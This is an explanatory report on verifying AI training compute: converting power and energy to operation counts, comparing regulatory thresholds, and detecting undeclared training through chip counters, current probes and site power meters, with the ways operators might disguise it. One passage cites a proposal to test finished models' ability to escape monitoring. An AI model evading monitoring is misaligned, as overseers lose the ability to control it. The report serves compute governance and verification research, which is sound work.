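An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Meta plans for 1.39 kW of site power per H100. A 90-day period is 7.776 million seconds.

1. One chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶ = 3.11 × 10²¹ operations during the run.
2. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.11 × 10²¹), or about 32,000 chips.
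3. At 1.39 kW each, these chips need about 45 MW.
4. Over 2,160 hours, they use about 96 GWh.

The same run needs roughly half the power and energy on the newer GB200. Ardestani and colleagues put the chip's training performance at 2.4 times that of an H100, and their plan for 86,000 GB200s at a 150 MW site allows 1.74 kW for each. At those figures, the run needs about 13,400 chips, 23 MW and 50 GWh.

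The power per chip is uncertain even for well-documented hardware. Meta's 150 MW may exclude 18 MW for cooling the buildings, which would raise the H100 figure from 45 to 50 MW. In its estimate of the power used by all AI chips sold, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's TDP by 2.5 to cover the whole facility. That gives 1.75 kW for an H100 and 56 MW for the run.

If the verifier has an energy total, the calculation is shorter. Dividing the facility power per chip by the chip's useful operations per second gives the energy per operation, which is about 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the H100 and 1.8 for the GB200. At 3.5 picojoules, 10²⁶ operations take about 96 GWh however long the run lasts. The run would draw 89 MW over 45 days or 22 MW over 180 days.

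Developers can also count operations from the model itself, without any power data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, the chips would take 67 days, draw 23 MW and use 37 GWh. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so an estimate of computation based on parameters and training tokens should count only those parameters. A regulator could ask for this estimate and one based on energy use, and seek an explanation if they differ by much more than a factor of two.

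### How the answer changes with utilisation and number format

The same H100 run looks quite different under other reasonable assumptions.

| Number format and utilisation | Chips | Power (MW) | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% | 64,300 | 89 | 193 |
| 16-bit, 40% | 32,150 | 45 | 96 |
| 16-bit, 60% | 21,400 | 30 | 64 |
| 8-bit, 40% | 16,100 | 22 | 48 |

The table assumes the same power per chip in every row. Chips that spend more time waiting draw less power on average, so the 20% row probably overstates the energy.

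The number format is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Models trained with the same number of operations in a shorter format usually perform nearly as well, so developers have a good reason to switch. EU guidance counts every operation equally, whatever its format. A developer that moves from 16 to 8 bits can therefore reach the same legal threshold with about half the energy.

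Commenting on the forum LessWrong under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit speed of NVIDIA's newest chips, the Vera Rubin generation, at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed, compared with the usual factor of two. The table below applies that ratio and assumes a 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation. It takes 4.3 kW per chip from Supermicro's whole-site figure.

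| Chip and format | Useful operations per second | Chips | Power (MW) | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 32,150 | 45 | 96 |
| GB200, at 2.4 times the H100 | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ | 13,400 | 23 | 50 |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 8,000 | 35 | 75 |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1,800 | 8 | 17 |

The 16-bit row does not show that Vera Rubin is less efficient than the GB200, because Supermicro's figure is for a site built to power the chips at their highest setting, whereas Meta's is for chips held below theirs. Utilisation may also be lower in 8-bit work, because the chips finish the arithmetic sooner and spend more time waiting for data. Even so, the choice of format can change the answer for one chip by a factor of about four, which is more than the difference between an H100 and a GB200.

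### What a fixed megawatt limit allows

A limit of 45 MW would allow 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on H100s, 1.9 × 10²⁶ on GB200s and, on the assumptions above, about 5.6 × 10²⁶ on Vera Rubin chips in 8-bit work. A limit fixed in megawatts therefore allows more computation with each generation of chips.

The same thing can happen within a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s, with 237 MW for its computing equipment. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Capacity per megawatt would rise 2.7-fold, from 840 to 2,290 H100-equivalents. A 100 MW limit would have to fall to about 37 MW to allow no more computing capacity in 2028 than it does today.

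Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. The unit lets a regulator add up different chips, but it doesn't measure what they achieve in practice. The worldwide average power per H100-equivalent is already well below Meta's 1.39 kW for the H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents that need over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.67 kW each.

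A megawatt figure also doesn't show what the chips are doing. A site that drew 23 MW for 90 days may have used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, answered users' questions or run thousands of small experiments. Telling these uses apart requires more detailed readings than a total.

### Why a perfect meter would not settle the count

Energy per operation varies with the workload, although the conversion treats it as a constant. It depends on the number format and on how much data the chip moves, since fetching a number from the chip's main memory takes far more energy than adding or multiplying it. Two jobs on the same chip can therefore use the same energy but perform very different numbers of operations.

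Energy use per operation can vary widely even when an operator isn't hiding anything. During inference, an H200 generating an answer for one user uses only about 1/200 of its arithmetic capacity. If it draws half its full power while doing so, each operation takes about 100 times as much energy as it would at full speed.

A site can also use energy on calculations that don't train a model, such as filler run to smooth power swings. If filler adds 10% to a site's energy use, a verifier who doesn't know about it will overestimate the useful computation by about 10%.

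A more accurate meter would not remove this uncertainty. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on NVIDIA's older A100 chips to calculate that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out undeclared computation slightly larger than the machine's full capacity in the declared number format.

A verifier should therefore convert an energy total into a range of possible operation counts. A training run that used 50 GWh on GB200s would have performed 0.5–1.5 × 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit precision and 20–60% utilisation, or up to 3 × 10²⁶ at 8-bit precision. The operator's records of the number format and utilisation can narrow that range, but the verifier then relies on those records being accurate.

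Counting operations on the chip would avoid the need to estimate computation from power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) classes tamper-resistant counters as still needing research. Ansari cites one estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years before enough chips have them. Power monitoring is available now, but Ansari rates it as suitable only for coarse detection.

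### How little computation recent models needed

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed this in December 2026 in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which credits rapid progress in algorithms. backslashN also quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports that the figure includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining.

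Training a model with just under 10²⁶ operations on GB200s needs no more than about 23 MW for 90 days, less than a sixth of the power of Meta's 150 MW site. At 10²⁵ operations, the same calculation gives 1,340 chips and 2.3 MW. Nineteen NVL72 racks would hold those chips and could fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre.

Nesov points out that the word "most" in the statement allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer training methods could now produce an equally capable model with a third as much. If so, a developer could match that model with 10²⁶ operations, but not with 10²⁵. Nesov is guessing from outside the company, but his reasoning shows why a regulator needs to know how much computation a dangerous capability requires, as well as how much a typical model used.

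backslashN argues that the disclosure is bad news for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters, since clusters too small to be monitored may soon be able to train dangerous models. That follows only if the training methods spread too, because a group with 1,340 chips but methods from two years ago could not reproduce a current Claude model.

### Thresholds in operations

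The United States set the best-known threshold in October 2023, when an executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of that. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the AI Act presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't present such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk.

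Experts disagree about whether these thresholds should rise or fall. Ansari notes that computation for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's limit to 10²⁶. Anthropic wants a lower limit in US rules, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. According to ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, company co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a limit of 10²⁶ can miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside the rules.

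McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He has no access to competitors' figures, so that comparison is uncertain. Kaplan's disclosure still weakens the case for raising the EU's limit. At 10²⁶, most 2026 Claude models would no longer fall under the automatic presumption.

A lower limit would bring in more companies as well as more models, which is why Anthropic's proposal includes a test of company size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This test would exempt universities and small firms, but it would also miss a small developer with an unusually efficient method.

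The number of operations is an imperfect guide to capability, even for a single developer. An alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit not to pass agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan prefers to test the finished model's capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring, and to measure how much AI contributes to developing new systems.

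Operation counts and these alternatives share a practical weakness, which is that the developer supplies the numbers. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check reported computation.

### Thresholds in chips

The revoked US order also covered clusters, applying to cloud companies whose clusters could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and were linked by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and they would need 139 MW at Meta's figure. If a GB200's peak is 2.4 times as high, about 41,700 of them would reach the same limit with 73 MW. Unlike a limit on a cluster's speed, a limit on megawatts does not account for better chips.

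However, a limit on a cluster's speed does not limit how long a run lasts. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the limit would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster half as fast would perform the same number in 58 days without triggering the cluster rule. The order's separate threshold for models would have covered that run, provided the developer reported it.

Counting chips is simpler, because an inspector can do it by walking through a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments can track the chips from the factory, then use inspectors and cameras to check that they stay where their owners say they are.

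A rule could exempt sites with few chips, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Even one such site could perform 10²⁵ operations in 58 days with H100s or 24 days with GB200s, and 10²⁶ operations in 241 days with GB200s. A chip limit needs the same updates as a megawatt limit, unless the rule counts H100-equivalents and states which number format it uses.

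Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, come closer to measuring computation. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours or 29 million GB200-hours at the speeds used above. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for these companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This method would miss customers who split their work across several cloud companies, and developers who own their chips. It would also count hours spent on inference unless the customer reported them separately.

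### Thresholds in site power

The main advantage of site power is that outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers use satellite images to identify a data centre's type of cooling and count its cooling units and fans, from which they estimate the power of the computing equipment. If they know how many chips of each type a site has, they calculate this power from the chip counts and the power of the servers instead, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes as more reliable. To get the site's total power, including cooling and other overheads, they multiply by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

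This conversion is precise enough to find large sites. Epoch AI's directory covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power, ranging from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. The conversion is not precise enough to apply a limit of, say, 45 MW to a site near that size, because the choice between 1.2 and 1.4 alone changes the result by 17%.

A power limit would also catch many sites that train no frontier models. Epoch AI found that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Cloud data centres, scientific supercomputers and cryptocurrency mines can also draw tens of megawatts. But a 45 MW limit would miss a run of 10²⁶ operations on GB200s that occupied a 23 MW site.

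| Trigger | What it could miss | What it could catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | Capable models trained efficiently, and runs that developers don't report | Large models with modest capabilities |
| Cluster speed | Smaller clusters that run for longer | Fast clusters that only run inference |
| Number of chips | Jobs spread over several small sites, and newer chips that each do more | Sites with many old chips, or with chips used only for inference |
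| Site power | Efficient sites, and jobs spread over several small ones | Inference sites, ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines |
| Company size, with a test for very large models | Small developers with efficient methods | Large companies whose big models pose little risk |

Site power is most useful for deciding which sites to investigate. A government that learns of an unexplained 100 MW site can find out who owns it and which chips it holds, then apply a rule based on computing operations.

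### What energy reports contain

Governments already collect energy data from data centres, but they use it for energy policy. The EU's 2024 regulation covers sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. By Meta's figure for the GB200, 500 kW is enough for fewer than 300 chips, so the regulation covers almost every site that could train a large model. Operators' annual reports include the site's total energy use and the energy used by its computing equipment. The public can see only combined figures for each country and for the EU as a whole.

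Annual energy totals are too coarse to reveal a training run. Suppose a 100 MW site uses 876 GWh in a year. At the energy per operation calculated above, that is enough for 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations on GB200s or 9.1 × 10²⁶ on H100s. The total doesn't show which chips the site has. A run of 10²⁶ operations on GB200s would use 50 GWh, or 6% of the total. If the site would otherwise have used those chips for inference, its annual total might hardly change.

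National surveys in the United States combine even more users. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, collects electricity sales from utilities by broad customer class, such as residential, commercial and industrial. It also surveys a sample of commercial buildings every few years. These surveys can help estimate how much electricity the sector uses, but they can't show what a particular site computed.

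Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must also document how much energy a model consumed, either as a known figure or as an estimate. This figure often isn't an independent check on the reported computation. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, says that developers will track training computation partly to derive energy consumption from it. If a developer understates its operations and then calculates energy from them, the two figures will still agree, so a regulator should ask whether the energy figure came from a meter.

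A few additions would make energy reports much more useful for checking computation:

- monthly or hourly energy in place of a yearly total
- the number and model of the accelerators on the site
- metered energy for the largest training run, with its dates, number format and utilisation

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so a regulator could receive it in confidence and publish only totals, as the EU does with its energy data.

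### Setting a power level for closer checks

A regulator can use the conversion to find the power below which a site could not have carried out a given run. The 45 MW example is unsuitable for this, because it assumes an older chip and average utilisation. The assumptions should instead be the most efficient that are realistic:

1. Take the threshold in operations from the law, such as 10²⁶.
2. Choose the longest run that the rule should cover, such as 180 days.
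3. Use the most efficient chip that the site could have, the highest plausible utilisation and the shortest number format that developers use for training.
4. Calculate the power, and repeat the calculation whenever a new generation of chips or a shorter format comes into use.

A GB200 chip doing 8-bit work at 60% utilisation performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, assuming the usual doubling of speed from 16 to 8 bits. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 180 days needs about 2,200 of these chips and 3.9 MW, less than a tenth of the first estimate. Vera Rubin chips would lower the power requirement further.

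Below that level, a site with GB200s could not have completed the run alone within 180 days, unless it used an even shorter number format. The regulator would still have to add up the power of sites with the same owner, since four 1 MW sites could share the work. For a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the level falls to 0.39 MW, or about eight of Meta's racks at the 49.2 kW reserved for each. A great many data centres draw more than that, for many different purposes, so a power threshold would exclude almost none of them.

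## How to check with a power meter whether a model is being trained

If an operator declares that a data centre runs only inference, a verifier can check this by measuring the site's power and looking for the swing that repeats with every training iteration.

The verifier can miss a training run or raise a false alarm at a site that is complying with its declaration. A more sensitive detector misses fewer training runs but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate is of little use without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

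When undeclared training is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make many of the alarms wrong. Suppose a verifier takes one recording at each of 1,000 sites, ten of which are training. If the detector catches 96% of training and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites, it will flag 9.6 training sites and 9.9 compliant ones on average. About half of the alarms would be wrong, so a single alarm is only a reason to look more closely.

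### Three places to measure

| | Chip counters | Probe on one chip's supply | Rack or site meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | One a second, for several quantities | 200,000 to 10 million a second | At least two a second |
| Evidence so far | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Two studies, each on one H200 | Simulated sites |
| Who controls the equipment | The operator | The verifier | The verifier |
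| Needed at a large site | Software on every server | A probe for every chip | A few meters |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre. Measuring each chip precisely gives smaller errors, but may require changing the servers to put a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Meta's 150 MW site would need about 83,000 sensors. If each sensor took 200,000 two-byte readings a second, together they would produce 33 gigabytes of data every second.

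A verifier could instead probe a random sample of chips. If 5% of a site's chips are training, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The sample must be random, and the verifier must be able to change it without notice.

### Counters on the chip

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters that NVIDIA's chips already provide. Once a second, the counters measure the chip's power, temperature and clock speeds, how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, and how much data moves in and out. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, including training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

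They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, identifying 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the program's training data and tested the program on it, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. A regulator might therefore not need to recalibrate the program for every new chip.

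At a site with 83,000 chips that run only inference, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would mean about 2,500 flagged chips at any moment. A large training job should cause far more alarms than that, so the verifier could set a threshold for the number of flagged chips across the whole site. But chips that run the same inference software may cause false alarms at the same time.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can't remove the energy signature of training, because the backward pass makes training on a token take about three times as much energy as processing it in inference. However, an inference chip that processes three times as many tokens could use the same energy. A power meter doesn't count tokens, so the ratio helps only a verifier who also has a reliable token count.

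Because the counters run on the operator's machines, the software that reads them could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a verifier would need:

- a way of reading the counters that the operator can't tamper with
- a digital signature showing that the readings are genuine and recent
- a check at start-up that nobody has altered the monitoring software

Kimpson and colleagues point out in their work on hidden computation that no tamper-resistant way of reading the counters exists yet. Counters are more useful to a cloud provider checking its customers, because the customers don't control the host machine.

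### A probe on the chip's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, monitored the current to one H200 accelerator without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current through the magnetic field, around the accelerator's power cables and took 10 million readings a second.

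The study used 930 power recordings of five seconds each. 680 of them covered 17 language models, with ten recordings of each model during inference and ten during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A random forest first classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on language models absent from its training data.

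The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the last step of an iteration, in which the chip changes the model's parameters. Inference has no such step. Memory speed limits the update, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the current dips briefly in a recognisable way.

A cheaper probe would probably work almost as well. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 Hz, and keeping only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, barely changed accuracy.

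The recordings may have been easier to classify than those from a large training job, because the researchers chose settings that put at least one complete optimizer update into every five-second training recording. In a job with 20-second iterations, a random five-second recording would catch the update at most a quarter of the time, so a verifier would need longer recordings.

### Checking against declared work

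A verifier can also check whether a chip's current matches the operator's declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small, 168-million-parameter language model. A program learned what the current looks like when the chip reads prompts, generates tokens or sits idle, and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches were flagged. This method needs no examples of the current during AI training.

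On a day of test recordings, the program caught all 188 episodes of training during declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated tokens for only about 28 minutes. No false alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour.

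The method depends on a good set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That mistake is easy to notice. It is more dangerous if the chip trains while the verifier is recording the reference, because the program can then classify training as normal and raise no alarm.

Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days, because an alarm based on a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson also recommends that inspectors occasionally run known training to check that the alarm still works. A commercial service with dozens of models would need a much larger reference than this experiment did, and Kimpson did not test the method at that scale.

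### Following the training rhythm in a site's power

The chips in a large training job all pause together, so the site's power rises and falls at the same rhythm. A site meter can show this pattern, but not the details of one chip's optimizer update, because it measures the combined power of thousands of chips.

The rhythm of the power draw during training drifts, because one overheated chip or congested cable can slow the whole job for seconds to hours. A detector tuned to one fixed frequency soon stops picking it up. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a signal whose frequency drifts.

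1. Record the site's power for five minutes and cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, calculate how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies from about 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each result by the median for its frame, and take the natural logarithm. This gives the contrast, which shows how far a frequency stands out.
4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that they form the path with the highest score. Contrast adds to the score, and every step to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point.
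5. Raise an alarm if the score is above a level that only 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed.

The score is an average over the frames:

score = (sum of the contrasts − number of frequency steps) ÷ 36

Suppose the path drifts by ten steps in total and its frequency is always five times as strong as the median. The score is (36 × ln 5 − 10) ÷ 36 = 1.33, above the alarm level of about 0.91. If the frequency were only three times as strong, the score would be 0.82, too low to trigger the alarm. One of the simulated inference recordings scored 0.73.

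The researchers had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated the site's power draw. For training, they used a model built for grid studies, from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In that model, computing takes up 55–80% of each iteration, and power falls by about 30% during data exchange. One large training run accounted for 90% of the AI load's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. For comparison, the researchers simulated a site with the same small jobs but inference in place of the large run.

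At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected every undisguised run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% at a drift of 0.4 Hz.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the recordings in a running test that raises an alarm only once enough evidence has built up. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

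Deliberate disguise lowers detection, to 43–87% for the hardest cases in the chip-counter study, and costs the operator training speed or extra computation.

### How fast the meter has to be

Most meters report an average over a short period, which weakens fast swings. For a swing with frequency f and an averaging period of τ seconds, the share of the signal that remains is

share = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

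with the angle in radians. For a training job that repeats 0.9 times a second, a half-second average gives πfτ = 1.41 and keeps 0.988 ÷ 1.41, or about 70% of the signal. A one-second average gives πfτ = 2.83 and keeps 0.309 ÷ 2.83, or about 11%. At exactly 1 Hz, a one-second average always covers one full cycle, so the signal disappears.

The main component of the power swing from 100,000 H100s has an amplitude of about 25 MW. If it repeated at 0.9 Hz, a meter that averages over half a second would show an amplitude of 17 MW, and one that averages over a full second would show 2.7 MW. A billing meter that averages over 15 minutes would show at most 10 kW, at a site that draws more than 100 MW.

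The simulations gave similar limits. The method worked well with at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with one-second averages, it detected only about a third of training runs.

A meter normally needs more than two readings a second to measure a rhythm faster than 1 Hz. Two were enough here because a faster rhythm still shows up, but at the wrong frequency. For example, a 1.3 Hz rhythm read twice a second looks like one at 0.7 Hz, which the method can follow just as well. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would remove the faster rhythm, so they need at least 3.4 readings a second. A verifier buying a new meter could ask for ten readings a second, each averaged over a tenth of a second, which keeps 99% of a 0.9 Hz signal.

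### What existing meters can show

| Instrument | Readings | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Typically one every 15 minutes to an hour | Energy use and the daily pattern |
| Meta's rack meters | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | The level of load, starts, stops and long dips |
| Grid control-room data | About one a second | Slow swings, and sites that rise and fall together |
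| Grid disturbance recorders | 30 or 60 a second | The rhythm of most training jobs |

Billing meters can't reveal the training rhythm. They can show that a site draws the same power day and night, which is unusual for live inference, but a site with a lot of batch inference can draw steady power too.

Ordinary rack sensors can show when a job starts or crashes, and may show a checkpoint, but they are too slow to follow iterations of about a second. If iterations last ten seconds, a one-second average keeps 98% of the signal, and a reading every three seconds is frequent enough to follow it. The method that Kimpson and colleagues tested doesn't search for rhythms that slow, but a verifier could extend it by using longer frames.

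The recorders that grid companies use to study disturbances are fast enough for this check, and the data-centre operator doesn't control them. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of field evidence on how data centres behave on the grid, describes a year of recordings by the Virginia utility Dominion that contained swings at about 0.40 Hz. The swings came from data-centre workloads, although they first looked like a stability problem on the grid. This shows that a workload's rhythm can be visible from the grid at real sites. Matching it to a particular training run would still require the operator's records.

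Slower grid data may help to find a training job that spans several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, compared one-second readings from several substations. Their index measures how much of the variation the sites have in common. If all N sites vary by the same amount and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the index is

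(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

The index is 0.33 for three independent sites and 0.87 for three sites with a correlation of 0.8. It clearly separated synchronised periods from normal ones on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. But the researchers assumed that each synchronised period lasts 10–30 seconds, which is much longer than the pause in most iterations, so the index may work less well for jobs with one-second cycles. It also can't be used to assess a single site.

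### What these methods can get wrong

The site-level results come from simulations, and the inference part of the model is less certain than the training part. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference model and haven't compared it with recordings. If real inference has a stronger rhythm than in the model, false alarms will be more common. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power. Later studies give such rates, but only for single chips and simulated sites.

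Tests on single chips can't show whether the site-level method works, because a chip that trains alone never waits for others, so its power hardly changes over an iteration. On one A100, the rhythm of the iterations changed the chip's power by only about 0.4%. Testing the method requires a real cluster and an external meter, and Kimpson and colleagues plan to run such a test in a later study.

Other loads can have a similar rhythm. In the simulations, detectors trained to recognise a training rhythm also flagged at least 97% of recordings of each of five loads that don't train a model. These included:

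- a non-AI calculation that repeats in a loop
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts
- a power controller that switches back and forth at 0.4 Hz

The A100's controller produced its own power oscillation at 0.31–0.45 Hz. In a large cluster, these oscillations should mostly cancel out across chips, whereas the power swings of a training job add up.

Loads outside the data centre can also interfere with the readings. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that NERC's May 2026 alert names AI training and electric arc furnaces, which melt steel, as the loads most likely to cause forced oscillations on the grid. A meter at a substation that also serves a steelworks could pick up oscillations from both, so the verifier's meter should be on the data centre's own supply.

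The site-level method relies on all chips keeping the same rhythm during training, so it may miss asynchronous training. Reinforcement learning is also likely to be harder to detect than pretraining, because the chips may share a rhythm only during updates.

Mixed workloads are a problem when a site is allowed to do some training but not a large run. The meter would also detect the rhythm of a permitted fine-tuning job, and that rhythm alone doesn't show how much computation the job uses. Measuring total energy as well helps only a little, because power readings put only loose bounds on the amount of computation.

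### When smoothing removes the signal

Grid operators want data centres to remove the power swings that a verifier would use to detect training. Southern Company, which owns utilities in the south-eastern United States, limits a site's swings at the grid connection to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. This range includes every frequency that Kimpson and colleagues search.

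This matters more under stricter limits. Reducing the 25 MW swing in the earlier example to 10 MW would leave 40% of the signal, while Ontario's draft limit of 0.35 MW would leave only 1.4%. In the simulations, removing half of the signal near the training rhythm lowered detection by at most two percentage points, but removing 90–100% of it at 1.0–1.2 Hz lowered detection to 45–63%. A large run might remain detectable under Southern Company's limit but would be much harder to detect under Ontario's. This comparison is rough because the simulated filter removed only part of the frequency range, and real smoothing may weaken all of it.

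If a battery hides the power swings of training from a meter at the grid connection, moving the meter can reveal them. Suppose the racks draw 100 MW for 0.8 seconds and 50 MW for 0.2 seconds in each training iteration, an average of 90 MW. A site battery that supplies 10 MW during the first part and takes in 40 MW during the second makes the load at the grid connection flat, ignoring losses. But a meter between the battery and the racks still shows the full 50 MW swing, and so does a meter on the battery.

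| Smoothing | Where the rhythm remains visible |
|---|---|
| Site battery | Between the battery and the racks, and on the battery's own connection |
| Storage in the racks | Inside each rack, between the storage and the servers |
| Filler computation or a power floor | Weaker or absent at every meter, because the chips themselves draw steadier power |

Energy storage inside the racks requires many more meters than a site battery does. Filler computation is an even harder problem, because it affects the readings wherever the meter is placed. In the simulations, the method still detected every run when extra work raised the power during pauses. But filler that removes the training pulses completely, as Meta's does, would leave much less signal to detect. A probe on a chip's power supply might distinguish filler from real training by faster patterns in the power draw, but this needs testing.

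An operator may smooth its load because the utility requires it, rather than to hide training. A regulator that wants both a stable grid and a way to check for training should decide where the meters will go before the site is built. The utility needs one at the grid connection to enforce its limits, and the verifier needs another between any energy storage and the racks. If the site smooths its load with filler computation or power floors, the verifier will need other evidence.

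### What power readings give away

Detailed power readings can reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which observers used physical signals from chips to work out a neural network's structure and parameters, and other research in which they reconstructed users' text from similar signals. An operator has good reason to object to a probe that takes millions of readings a second, especially if a foreign government owns it.

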